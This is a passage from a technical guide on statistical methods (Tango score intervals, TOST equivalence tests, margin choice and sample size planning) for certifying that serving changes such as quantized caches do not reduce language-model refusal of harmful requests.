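*Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions* (Tango, 1998) gives an interval that works even when few or no outcomes change. The Wald method estimates the standard error once, from the observed counts. Tango's method, called a score interval, recalculates the standard error for each possible value of the true net difference, assuming that value is correct, and keeps the values that the data don't reject.

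Write θ for a possible net difference, positive for a loss. The test statistic is

z(θ) = (b − c − nθ)/√[n(2q + θ(1 − θ))]

where q is the best estimate of the chance that a prompt goes from unsafe to safe if θ is the true net difference. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a convenient way to calculate it:

q = (√(B² − 4AC) − B)/(2A), with A = 2n, B = (2n − b + c)θ − b − c, and C = −cθ(1 − θ)

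The 90 percent interval contains every θ for which z(θ) is between −1.645 and 1.645. When θ is zero, the formula reduces to (b − c)/√(b + c), so McNemar's test is a special case of Tango's. When b and c are both zero, the limits are ±1.645²/(n + 1.645²), or ±2.6 percentage points for 100 prompts.

Tango's interval is slightly too narrow in that last case. It would let an operator certify a 3-point margin after 88 prompts without a change, while the exact calculation requires 99. If the true loss were 3 points and gains never occurred, 88 prompts would show no change 6.9 percent of the time, so the risk of a false certificate would exceed 5 percent. When no prompt changes, the exact bound is safer and just as easy to calculate.

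The methods disagree much more after a single loss. Suppose an operator runs 100 harmful requests and finds one loss and no gains. The net difference is 1 point, and the Wald standard error is √[(0.01 − 0.0001)/100], or 0.995 points. The Wald interval runs from a gain of 0.64 points to a loss of 2.64. For Tango's upper limit, q is zero, so θ solves (100θ − 1)/√[100θ(1 − θ)] = 1.645, which gives 4.36 points.

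| Method, for b = 1, c = 0, n = 100 | 90 percent interval | Loss of 3 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.64-point gain to 2.64-point loss | Yes |
| Tango's score interval | 1.66-point gain to 4.36-point loss | No |
| Bootstrap (percentile) | 0 to 3-point loss | No, the limit is on the margin |
| Bonett–Price | 1.81-point gain to 3.77-point loss | No |
| Exact bound on losses | Loss of up to 4.66 points | No |

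The Wald interval is too narrow here. If the true loss were exactly 3 points and gains never occurred, the chance of seeing at most one loss in 100 prompts would be 0.97¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.03 × 0.97⁹⁹, or 19 percent. An operator who relied on the Wald interval would therefore certify such a change at least 19 percent of the time, although the stated risk is 5 percent.

Tango's simulations show the same fault. He set the true loss equal to the 10-point margin, made every changed outcome a loss, and ran each test at a nominal 5 percent level. The test based on the Wald standard error wrongly declared equivalence 18.7 percent of the time with 30 pairs and 8.7 percent with 80 pairs. The score test's error rates were 4.4 and 3.6 percent.

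One of Tango's examples is a trial in which 44 patients used two methods of disinfecting contact lenses in turn. Heat was effective for all 44 and hydrogen peroxide for 43. The investigators tested for a difference, got a p-value of 0.5 and concluded that the methods were equivalent. Tango calls this inference "not acceptable". His own test, with a margin of 10 percentage points, narrowly supports their conclusion. It gives a p-value of 0.044, and the 90 percent interval extends to a disadvantage of 9.6 points for hydrogen peroxide. A strictly exact test at the 5 percent level would narrowly fail to establish equivalence, because if the true disadvantage were 10 points and heat never did worse for any patient, there would be a 5.7 percent chance of at most one failure in 44.

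### Exact, bootstrap and adjusted intervals

The exact bound in the table is calculated from the number of losses alone. It is the loss rate at which at most one loss in 100 prompts would occur 5 percent of the time. Since gains can only reduce the net loss, the bound is safe to use for a non-inferiority claim. Under this bound, a single lost refusal raises the minimum sample for a 3-point margin from 99 prompts to 157. The bound is needlessly strict when there are many gains. For the 1,000 requests with 22 losses and 18 gains, it is about 3.1 points, while the upper limit of Tango's interval is 1.48 points.

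Some intervals labelled "exact" are much worse. The method behind them treats the number of changed prompts as fixed, calculates an exact interval for the share of changes that are losses, and converts it back into a net difference. For one loss in 100 prompts, the interval runs from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 1.0, because the calculation fixes the discordance rate at the observed 1 percent, although the true rate could be higher. In Tango's simulations with changes in only one direction, 95 percent intervals of this type contained the true difference less than 40 percent of the time.

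Bootstrap intervals are also unreliable in small samples. With one loss and no gains, no resample can contain a gain, so the lower limit can't fall below zero. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and warns against using bootstrap intervals at that size. The Bonett–Price interval adds one imaginary loss and one imaginary gain, then applies the Wald formula. It is easy to calculate by hand and never has zero width. But it is more lenient than Tango's interval in the table, and with no changes in 100 prompts its upper limit on the loss is only 2.3 points, compared with the exact limit of 2.95.

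Tango's interval is a sensible default for most certificates, with the exact bound as a check when only a few scores change. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* notes that the interval gives the same decisions as a score test by Nam that has become a standard for planning paired studies. Both methods use only pairs with two observed outcomes. If a request times out under the new serving state, its pair drops out of the analysis unless the operator has a rule for scoring it, so the analysis could lose the prompts that the change affected most.

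The choice of interval matters little when many scores change. With 22 losses and 18 gains in 1,000 prompts, the Wald interval ends at a loss of 1.44 points and Tango's at 1.48. The operator should still declare the interval method and the margin before seeing the results, because someone who chooses after seeing one loss in 100 prompts can pick the interval that passes.

### Reading the two tests together

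McNemar's test and TOST have different null hypotheses, so either can be significant without the other. Lakens describes the four combinations. Here are invented results for four serving changes, each tested on 1,000 harmful requests with a margin of 2 points. The McNemar p-values use the mid-p version that Fagerland and colleagues recommend, and the intervals are Tango's.

| Losses (b) | Gains (c) | McNemar p-value | 90 percent interval | McNemar rejects? | TOST passes? | Correct conclusion |
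|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 18 | 0.53 | 0.7-point gain to 1.5-point loss | No | Yes | The test detected no difference, and any loss is smaller than 2 points. |
| 10 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.4-point to 1.6-point loss | Yes | Yes | Safety fell, but by less than 2 points. |
| 60 | 30 | 0.002 | 1.5-point to 4.6-point loss | Yes | No | Safety fell, and the loss may be larger than 2 points. |
| 70 | 55 | 0.18 | 0.3-point gain to 3.4-point loss | No | No | The data are compatible with no loss and with a loss of more than 2 points. |

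The change with ten losses and one gain is a real loss of safety, but it still qualifies for a certificate. The operator has to report both facts, and "no change in safety" would be false. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, reports a similar case. It compared 12 models' scores in the two languages on 900 matched puzzles per model. McNemar's test found a difference for four of the models, but all 12 passed a paired TOST with a margin of 10 points. The paper calls the four "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". That description depends heavily on the margin, since the largest of the four differences, 4.8 points, could not have passed with a margin of 3.

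With 60 losses and 30 gains, the operator can't certify the change, but also hasn't shown that the loss is larger than the 2-point margin, because the interval starts at 1.5 points. The whole interval would have to lie above 2 points to show that. With 80 losses and 30 gains, the interval runs from 3.3 to 6.8 points, so the operator has shown that the loss is larger than the margin.

*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* gives a less clear-cut example of detecting a difference without settling whether the conditions are equivalent. The paper compared measures of a model's confidence under three pairs of conditions on 198 science questions, with an equivalence margin fixed in advance. All three equivalence tests were inconclusive. For one pair, which differed in how randomly the model chose its tokens, the interval excluded zero, so the data showed the direction of the difference but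 not whether it was small enough to ignore.

Operators are most likely to misreport the change with 70 losses and 55 gains. "No statistically significant change in safety" is true of both this change and the one with 22 losses and 18 gains. The honest conclusion for 70 losses and 55 gains is that 1,000 prompts were not enough to decide.

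## How large a change may be called immaterial

An operator who declares a margin of 3 percentage points accepts up to 30,000 extra harmful answers per million harmful requests. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the answers contain, how many such requests arrive and who gets hurt.

### Two points or three

Singh registered a margin of 2 points before auditing claims about compressed models, and leaves the choice of margin in other cases to the practitioner. The paper calls 2 points "the margin the field implicitly uses", although none of the claims it audited stated a margin. Singh applies the figure to accuracy on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so it was not chosen as a limit on changes in dangerous replies.

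Kadadekar uses a margin of 3 points throughout a series of studies on serving and safety. *Technical Report 149* (Kadadekar, 2026), which compares 16-bit and FP8 caches, calls this margin a "convention" inherited from earlier studies in the same project, Banterhearts. The project's *Phase 6 Decision Whitepaper* (2026) defines 3 points as the threshold below which a change in the refusal rate is "operationally inert", but does not estimate how many harmful answers a 3-point change would let through.

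Some of the project's verdicts depend on the exact margin. In *Technical Report 145*, an earlier study of the FP8 cache, one model failed because its safety score changed by 3.1 points. The whitepaper reports that the cache's effect varied by 2.99 points between serving settings and counts this as within the margin. But 2.99 is the observed spread, with no allowance for sampling error, so it would not pass a TOST.

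*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which measures how programs wrapped around a model alter its safety scores, gives a fuller argument for its margin of 2 points. It describes this as the smallest difference likely to affect a deployment decision, and as smaller than the spread between models on any of its benchmarks. The first reason at least relates to a real decision, but the second is weak, because a wide gap between two models doesn't make a loss of safety in either acceptable. The paper also gives results for margins of 1, 3 and 5 points, so readers who disagree with 2 can use one of those instead.

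### The same three points at different baselines

Suppose a model complies with 1 percent of harmful requests before a serving change and 4 percent after it. That is an increase of 3 percentage points, and an operator with a 3-point margin could certify any slightly smaller increase. But the model now complies four times as often, and someone who keeps rewording a request would need 25 attempts on average to get an answer, down from 100.

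A relative margin limits the ratio of the new harmful-compliance rate to the old one. Here is what a 3-point absolute margin and a 50 percent relative margin would each allow:

| Harmful compliance before | Harmful answers per million, before | Limit with a 3-point margin | Limit with a 50 percent relative margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 31,000 | 1,500 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 40,000 | 15,000 |
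| 5% | 50,000 | 80,000 | 75,000 |
| 20% | 200,000 | 230,000 | 300,000 |

The two margins allow the same increase when the baseline is 6 percent. The relative margin is stricter below that baseline, and the absolute margin is stricter above it.

The argument for an absolute margin is that 30,000 extra answers do the same damage whatever the baseline was. The argument for a relative margin is that the gravest requests often have very low baselines, because developers have worked hardest to prevent compliance with them. A 3-point allowance there could undo most of that work. But a relative margin is useless when the baseline is zero, because 50 percent more than zero is still zero. In *Technical Report 149*, for example, three small models refused every request in two of the four test sets, under both cache formats. An operator can declare both margins and require the change to pass the stricter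 one, except where the baseline is zero, where a small absolute allowance applies instead.

Testing a relative margin takes a small change to the earlier method. Let y be 1 if a reply is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and let R be the largest acceptable ratio, here 1.5. Each prompt gets the score

u = y(new) − R × y(old)

The average of u is negative when the new unsafe rate is less than R times the old one. The change passes if the average plus 1.645 standard errors is still below zero.

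Suppose 1,000 harmful requests produce 8 replies that are unsafe both times, 3 losses and 2 gains. Harmful compliance rises from 1.0 to 1.1 percent, far inside a 3-point margin. The average of u is −0.004 and its standard error is 0.0031, so the upper limit is 0.001 and the change fails the relative test. With the same proportions in 10,000 requests, the upper limit would be −0.002 and the change would pass. (With so few unsafe replies, the smaller calculation is only approximate.)

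Kadadekar's study of speculative decoding adds Cohen's h, a measure that magnifies differences near 0 and 100 percent. For two rates p₁ and p₂, it is the difference between 2 arcsin √p₁ and 2 arcsin √p₂. Under the study's cutoff of 0.1, harmful compliance could rise from 1 percent to 2.2 percent, or from 20 percent to 24.1 percent. Kadadekar says 0.1 corresponds to less than 3 percentage points when the safe-response rate is between 80 and 98 percent, but at 80 percent it is about 4 points.

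Kadadekar also based the cutoff on the results, setting it at about four times the largest difference in the data. Kadadekar acknowledges that this is circular and suggests 0.2 as a "conservative default" for other users. For a claim of equivalence, 0.2 is more lenient than Kadadekar's cutoff. It would allow a rise from 1 percent to 3.95 percent, almost the quadrupling described above.

### Working back from harm

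An operator can instead set the margin by dividing the number of extra harmful answers it would accept by the number of harmful requests it expects. If it expects 200,000 requests for help with fraud before the next evaluation and would accept 2,000 extra answers, the margin is 1 percentage point. If it expects as many requests about chemical weapons but would accept at most 100 extra answers, the margin is 0.05 percentage points. By the formula for unchanged scores, certifying this smaller margin would take about 6,000 prompts, with no change in score on any of them.

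Both inputs are uncertain, because operators may not know how many harmful requests they receive, and test prompts may be easier or harder to refuse than real ones. Still, the calculation lets others see the judgement and dispute it. An operator who can't run 6,000 prompts can declare a wider margin and publish how many extra answers to harmful requests it would allow.

### Margins in medicine and psychology

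Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, because many trials test only whether a new drug is not much worse than an established one. ICH E9, an international guideline on trial statistics from 1998, defines the equivalence margin as the largest clinically acceptable difference and requires investigators to state it in the trial protocol. ICH E10 (2000), on the choice of control groups, adds that the margin can't exceed the smallest benefit the established drug would reliably have over a placebo, since otherwise a drug that does nothing could pass.

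The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on non-inferiority trials sets the margin in two steps. Suppose earlier trials show that the established drug reliably prevents at least 3 deaths per 100 patients. That benefit, called M1, is the largest margin allowed. The investigators then use clinical judgement to choose a smaller margin, M2. In trials of heart drugs, M2 is often half of M1, which here would be 1.5 deaths per 100.

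The first step carries over badly to language models. Suppose a model would comply with 60 percent of harmful requests without safety training and 1 percent with it. A rule that preserved half of this 59-point benefit would let harmful compliance rise to about 30 percent. The second step, deciding explicitly how much harm is acceptable before the data arrive, does carry over. However, patients who take a slightly less effective drug may get fewer side effects in exchange, while the victims of a harmful answer gain nothing from a cheaper cache. This is a reason to set a smaller margin than the medical habit of halving would suggest.

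Psychologists call the smallest difference that would matter in theory or in practice the "smallest effect size of interest". They often can't say what it is, so they use substitutes. In Lakens's example about organic food, the margin of 0.384 was the difference that the original study had a 33 percent chance of detecting. This is a sensible standard for judging a replication, but the margin widens as the original study gets smaller, and it is unrelated to harm.

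Another substitute is to set the margin at half a standard deviation. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) cites this rule for listeners' ratings, where it would give 0.44 points on a 5-point scale, and chooses a stricter 0.25. For harmful compliance with a baseline of 1 percent, the standard deviation of the yes-or-no outcome is about 10 percentage points, so the rule would give a margin of about 5 points, and the rate could rise from 1 percent to about 6 percent.

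Some researchers set the margin after seeing the data, by choosing the smallest one the result would pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports such figures but calls them "exclusion bounds", because they show only which effects the data rule out. When a bound is wider than any margin the researchers could defend, the paper treats the result as inconclusive. An operator can honestly publish an exclusion bound if it doesn't present the bound as a standard the change met. Cloudflare comes close to presenting one that way when it calls the quality of its 4-bit GLM model "indistinguishable" because accuracy stayed within 0.8 points of the 8-bit version.

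### An average can hide one kind of harm

Suppose an operator runs 100 requests in each of ten categories of harm. After the change, the model stops refusing 15 requests about chemical weapons, the category that matters most, and no other result changes. The refusal rate falls by 15 points in that category but by only 1.5 points overall. Tango's 90 percent interval for the overall loss extends to 2.3 points, so the change passes if the margin is 3 points.

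*Safety Under Scaffolding* found a milder version of this. One of the scaffolds it tested, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and using tools. Overall, the model's results with ReAct were equivalent to its results without a scaffold, within 2 points. Equivalence also held on three of the four benchmarks separately, but it wasn't established on the one that measures over-refusal. The difference there wasn't necessarily larger than 2 points, but an operator couldn't certify over-refusal from the overall result.

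The remedy is to set a separate margin for each category that would matter on its own, and to test each category with enough prompts. Existing test sets are often too small. *Technical Report 149* breaks down HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and finds that nearly all the variation comes from requests to reproduce copyrighted text. For one model, only 57 of those requests had usable scores under both caches, so a single changed reply moved the rate by 1.75 points. Even if no replies changed, 57 prompts would be too few to certify a 3-point margin.

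### Small losses add up

An operator might quantize the cache one month and the weights the next, then install new software and move to different chips. If each new setup is compared only with the previous one, every comparison can pass while safety steadily falls.

Suppose harmful compliance starts at 1 percent and each of five changes adds 0.8 percentage points. The margin is 2 points, and each evaluation is large enough that its 90 percent interval extends 0.3 points on either side of the estimate. For simplicity, assume every estimate equals the true increase.

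| Change | Harmful compliance | Harmful answers per million | Upper limit on loss since previous state | Upper limit on loss since original state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 18,000 | 1.1 points, passes | 1.1 points, passes |
| 2 | 2.6% | 26,000 | 1.1 points, passes | 1.9 points, passes |
| 3 | 3.4% | 34,000 | 1.1 points, passes | 2.7 points, fails |
| 4 | 4.2% | 42,000 | 1.1 points, passes | 3.5 points, fails |
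| 5 | 5.0% | 50,000 | 1.1 points, passes | 4.3 points, fails |

The operator would hold five valid certificates for a model that gives five times as many harmful answers as it did at the start. If each loss were just under the margin, harmful compliance would reach almost 11 percent. Relative margins don't solve the problem, because the increases compound. Five increases of 50 percent make harmful answers 7.6 times as common.

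Clinical researchers call it biocreep when each new drug is tested against the last one that passed and the standard slips with every generation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* likewise warns that its bounds don't limit the "slow accumulation" of small effects over repeated runs of a pipeline.

Comparing every change with the original serving state prevents this. In the example, the operator would have to stop at the third change or reverse one of the first two. The public assurance also depends on this comparison, because the model passed its safety tests in the original state. The operator should keep the original replies and score them again alongside the new ones, because a change of scorer could otherwise look like a change in safety.

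### Whether to limit changed scores as well

A compressed model can lose and gain the same number of correct answers, which leaves its accuracy unchanged. In Singh's collection of public results, 145 comparisons showed exactly the same accuracy before and after compression, but in 128 of them the model got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a model lost 34 correct answers out of 198 and gained 34 others.

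The main argument for a second limit, on the discordance rate, is that gains can offset more serious losses in the net difference. Suppose 1,000 harmful requests produce 50 losses and 50 gains. The net difference is zero and its 90 percent interval extends 1.7 points either way, so the change passes if the margin is 2 points. But if the losses concern weapons and the gains concern insults, the change has made the model more dangerous.

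There are good arguments against limiting the discordance rate, the share of scores that differ between two runs. Scores can differ even when the serving state is unchanged. When Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B a second time, 1.3 percent of scores differed, so a limit below that level would fail a model compared with itself. Scoring errors can also raise the rate. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), a reviewer read 63 replies whose safety scores seemed to change with batch size and found only 17 real changes in behaviour. Many of the others were refusals in different words. The rate also counts improvements, so a change that turned 60 harmful answers into refusals, without turning any refusals into harmful answers, could still fail.

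A limit on discordance can also miss a real problem. In another part of the same study, Kadadekar varied which other requests shared a batch. The experiment found no overall effect, though it could reliably detect only changes of 4.7 points or more. The number of safety scores that changed was 31, few enough to fall within most limits, but 28 of them changed towards unsafe replies. Kadadekar recommends reporting rare changes of this kind separately from the overall result.

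A limit on lost refusals alone, b/n, addresses the safety concern better than a limit on all changed scores. The operator should set it by comparison with a second run of the old serving state. Suppose the new state loses 50 refusals in 1,000 requests. If the second run of the old state also loses about 50, the change has added little. If it loses only three, the new state no longer refuses dozens of requests that the old one reliably refused, and the operator should read those replies before deciding whether refusals gained on other requests make up for them.

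## How many prompts are needed, and what could have been missed

The number of prompts an operator needs to run depends on the margin it has declared, the error rates it will accept and how many scores are likely to change. For a given number of prompts, the same arithmetic gives the minimum detectable effect (MDE), the smallest true difference that a test of no difference would probably have caught.

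### The smallest loss a test would detect

Suppose an evaluator runs n prompts under both serving states and tests for a difference at the 5 percent level. Let p be the discordance rate and δ the true net difference. The standard error derived earlier is then √[(p − δ²)/n]. Since δ² is usually tiny, √(p/n) is a close approximation, and it never understates the standard error.

A two-sided test reports a difference when the observed value is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true loss were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all evaluations would land below the cut-off by chance, and the power would be 50 percent. To reach 80 percent, the true loss has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, because a normal variable falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 20 percent of the time. This gives:

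MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(p/n) = 2.80 × √(p/n)

The general form is (z₁₋α/2 + z₁₋β) × √(p/n), where α is the significance level, 1 − β is the power, and z_q is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability q. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (Zhuang, Li and Fan, 2026) proposes the formula for planning comparisons of quantized models and credits the mathematics to earlier work on paired studies by Miettinen (1968), Connor (1987) and Lachin (1992). If 10 percent of scores change, the MDE is 8.9 points with 100 prompts and 4.0 points with 500.

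Here are the MDEs, in percentage points, for several discordance rates. The last row is for an evaluator who treats the two runs as separate samples rather than paired ones, with a safe-response rate of about 90 percent in each.

| Discordance rate | 100 prompts | 500 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 5% | none | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 8.9 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
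| Pairing ignored | 11.9 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 1.7 |

"None" means the formula gives an MDE larger than the discordance rate, which the net difference can't exceed. With 100 prompts and a discordance rate of 5 percent, the test has low power even if every change is a loss, because a two-sided exact test needs at least six changes, and that many would occur only 38 percent of the time.

The unpaired figures come from replacing the discordance rate p with 2r(1 − r), where r is the safe-response rate. Pairing therefore helps most when the model fails on the same prompts in both serving states. If a model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests in each state but its failures in one state are independent of those in the other, p and 2r(1 − r) are both about 2 percent, and pairing does not reduce the number of prompts needed.

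A test can still detect a loss smaller than the MDE, but it will do so less often. With 500 prompts and 10 percent discordance, it would miss a true loss of 4 points one time in five, and a true loss of 2 points about seven times in ten. In Calver's retrieval trials at 32,000 tokens, where 8 of 100 outcomes changed, the MDE was 7.9 points. A non-significant result was therefore likely even if the quantized cache had lowered accuracy by several points.

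A one-sided test uses 1.645 in place of 1.96, which lowers the multiplier to 2.49. With 500 prompts and 10 percent discordance, the MDE is then 3.5 points instead of 4.0. An operator who quotes an MDE should say whether it is for a one-sided or two-sided test.

### A pilot that didn't count the changes

Zhuang and colleagues illustrated the formula with a pilot study of four models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters. They ran each model in 16-bit precision and again with its weights in NF4, a 4-bit format, on 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. The largest of the 16 differences was a 3.2-point drop for OPT-2.7B on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

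They kept only the total scores, so they had to assume a discordance rate, which they set at 10 percent in their main calculation. At that rate the minimum detectable effect (MDE) is 4.0 points, and none of the 16 differences reaches it. At 5 percent the MDE is 2.8 points, and the WinoGrande difference exceeds it. They conclude that nobody can tell whether that difference is detectable without the counts of losses and gains, and they recommend reporting any effect below the MDE as "not power-distinguishable at this sample size" rather than as small.

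That recommendation is right to reject "small", but an evaluator who followed it literally could dismiss a real loss. The MDE refers to the true difference, and an observed difference smaller than the MDE can still be statistically significant. If 10 percent of the WinoGrande scores did change, a fall of 3.2 points would mean 33 losses and 17 gains, for which McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.024. The fall would be significant at the 5 percent level unless more than 66 of the 500 scores had changed. However, because it is the largest of 16 differences, it would not remain significant after a correction for multiple tests. An evaluator who has results should test them, and use the MDE to describe how large a difference the test could detect.

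The pilot also shows how easily an evaluator can use the wrong sample size. Zhuang and colleagues split each set of 500 questions into five groups of 100. The MDE is 8.9 points for one group and 4.0 for the average of all five, the same as for 500 questions in one group, so splitting the questions adds no power. The spread of scores between groups is also a poor estimate of the noise in a paired comparison, because most of that spread comes from some groups having easier questions, which affects both versions of the model.

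The template for registering a study in advance has five entries: the number of paired prompts, the significance level and power, an upper limit on the discordance rate with a reason for it, the resulting MDE, and a promise to keep every prompt's result. Under the last entry, the evaluator also computes a Wilson interval (a confidence interval for a percentage that works well with small counts) for the discordance rate. If its upper end is above the declared limit, the evaluator recalculates the MDE with the higher figure.

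Suppose an operator plans for 5 percent discordance with 500 prompts, and 30 scores change. The observed rate is 6 percent, and its 95 percent Wilson interval extends to 8.4 percent. Recalculating the MDE at that upper limit raises it from 2.8 points to 3.6. This rule is sensible for safety evaluations too, because it prevents an operator who guessed too low a discordance rate from claiming more sensitivity than the evaluation had.

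### Prompts needed to affirm equivalence

The minimum detectable effect (MDE) applies to a test for a difference. An operator who wants a certificate has to plan for a different kind of power, the chance that the equivalence test passes when the change is harmless. If this chance is low, the operator will often run an evaluation and fail to certify a harmless change.

Singh publishes tables of how many questions this takes. The formula is

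n = [(1.645 + 0.84) × √p / m]²

where m is the margin. It assumes that the true difference is zero. Singh took the discordance rates from 1,707 public comparisons of compressed models with their originals. For a margin of 2 points and the median discordance rate over all the comparisons, 12 percent, the formula gives 1,855 questions.

The number of questions needed rises with discordance, the share of questions whose score changes, and the formula doesn't include difficulty. A question that a model gets wrong both before and after compression adds no noise to the comparison, however hard it is. GPQA, a set of science questions, is harder than MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects. The median accuracy of the uncompressed models was 37 percent on GPQA and 49 percent on MMLU. Yet GPQA needs 749 questions and MMLU needs 2,164, because compression typically changed 4.8 percent of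 the scores on GPQA and 14 percent on MMLU.

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. For MMLU, a 3-point margin needs 962 questions, a 2-point margin needs 2,164, and a 1-point margin needs 8,656. Treating the two runs as independent samples would raise the number for a 2-point margin to 7,727.

However, these numbers are too low to give TOST the stated 80 percent power. To pass, the observed difference has to be at least 1.645 standard errors inside the margin on both sides. Singh's formula sets the margin at 1.645 + 0.84 standard errors, so the observed difference has to fall within 0.84 standard errors of zero. When the true difference is zero, the observed difference falls above that range 20 percent of the time and below it another 20 percent, so the power is 60 percent.

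The observed difference falls within 1.28 standard errors of zero 80 percent of the time, so the correct multiplier is 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93. This raises every count by about 39 percent.

| Benchmark | Median discordance | Singh's count for a 2-point margin | Count for 80 percent power with TOST |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 3.4% | 519 | 720 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
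| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

In the appendix that derives the formula, Singh explains that 1.645 is correct because TOST consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5 percent level. That is true, but it explains only the significance level, not the 0.84. Lakens splits the 20 percent chance of failure between the two sides, as above. Shieh (2016) does the same in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* whenever the true difference is zero. In one of Lakens's tables, a comparison of two separate groups with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations needs 429 people per group, whereas Singh's multiplier would give 310.

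The error means that an operator who runs 1,855 prompts on a change with no effect will fail to get a certificate two times in five. It doesn't make false certificates more likely, because the test still limits that risk to 5 percent.

Singh's counts are correct for a non-inferiority test, which checks only for worsening. An operator can use them unchanged for harmful compliance but needs the larger counts for a two-sided test of over-refusal.

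Singh also claims that detecting a difference as large as the margin takes more questions than certifying equivalence. Whether it does depends on which tests are being compared. These are the requirements for a 2-point difference or margin, with 12 percent discordance and 80 percent power:

| Aim | Multiplier | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a 2-point loss, one-sided test | 2.49 | 1,855 |
| Rule out a 2-point loss when there is none (non-inferiority) | 2.49 | 1,855 |
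| Detect a 2-point difference, two-sided test | 2.80 | 2,355 |
| Rule out a 2-point difference either way when there is none (TOST) | 2.93 | 2,570 |

With the corrected multiplier, certifying equivalence takes about 9 percent more prompts than detecting a difference with the usual two-sided test. Lakens likewise says that equivalence tests need slightly larger samples than traditional tests.

### Planning a safety evaluation

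None of the eleven benchmark families in Singh's table is a safety test, and Singh warns against applying the figures to other benchmarks, so an operator has to measure discordance on its own set of harmful requests. If a pilot with 200 requests finds six changed scores, a rate of 3 percent, the formula gives 464 prompts for a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin. But the Wilson interval for that rate extends to 6.4 percent, which would require about 990 prompts. The operator should plan for the higher number or accept a greater risk that the test will fail to show non-inferiority. Singh similarly advises cautious planners to use the 75th percentile of discordance in the benchmark tables instead of the median, which raises the published count for GSM8K from 1,184 to 3,068.

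The formula gives too few prompts when changes are very rare. With a discordance rate of 0.5 percent and a 2-point margin, it gives 77, but the exact calculation showed that 149 are needed even if no score changes. A single loss raises the minimum to 236. If losses and gains are equally likely, an operator who runs 236 prompts has an 88 percent chance of seeing at most one loss and passing the exact test. An operator who expects few changes should plan with exact probabilities like these.

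All of these counts assume that the new serving state is exactly as safe as the old one. If the true loss is 1 point and the margin is 2, the test has only the remaining 1 point to work with. Shieh accordingly puts the margin minus the true difference in the denominator, where the simple formula has the margin alone. Here is the effect with 12 percent discordance, a 2-point margin and 80 percent power:

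| True loss | Prompts for non-inferiority | Prompts for TOST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,855 | 2,570 |
| 0.5 points | 3,300 | 3,350 |
| 1 point | 7,420 | 7,420 |
| 1.5 points | 29,700 | 29,700 |

The two tests need nearly the same number of prompts once the true loss is half a point or more, because a test is then very unlikely to fail by showing too large a gain. Singh notes that the number needed grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin, and therefore calls the published counts lower bounds.

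An operator rarely has reason to assume that the true loss is zero, since quantization discards information. Planning for a loss of a quarter or half of the margin is more realistic. If that requires more prompts than the operator can run, the operator can declare a wider margin before the evaluation and justify it, or publish the difference and its interval without a certificate.

### Power calculated from the result

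When asked whether a study with a non-significant result had enough power, many researchers treat the observed difference as the true one and calculate the power to detect it. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found a large literature recommending such calculations to help interpret results, and called the approach "fundamentally flawed". *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* still lists it as a common reporting error.

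Calculating observed power adds nothing to the p-value because both depend only on z, the observed difference divided by its standard error. Observed power is essentially the chance that a normal variable with mean z exceeds 1.96. As *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* points out, a p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives an observed power of 50 percent. Any larger p-value gives lower observed power, so a non-significant result always seems to come from an underpowered study.

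Observed power can also make the better evidence look worse. In two of the earlier examples with 1,000 harmful requests and a 2-point margin, the change with 22 losses and 18 gains passed the equivalence test, and the one with 70 losses and 55 gains was inconclusive. The observed power is 10 percent for the first and 27 percent for the second, so someone who judged the evaluations by observed power would trust the inconclusive one more.

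Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) correctly argues that this criticism doesn't apply to every power calculation done after the data arrive. The observed discordance rate, (b + c)/n, measures how noisy the comparison was, and an evaluator can legitimately use it to recalculate the MDE, as in the template above. It is a mistake to use the observed net difference, (b − c)/n, as the effect to be detected. With 125 changes in 1,000 prompts, the MDE is 3.1 points whether the changes split 70 to 55 or 63 to 62.

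Even a legitimate power calculation can't replace an equivalence test, as Schuirmann's analysis of the power approach showed.

*Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* argues that once a trial is over, the confidence interval matters and power has no role. In one of its examples, a kidney cancer trial, the stated power assumed that the new treatment would cut the rate of progression or death to 71 percent of the comparison group's rate. The trial's estimate was 39 percent, so the stated power didn't help in interpreting the result.

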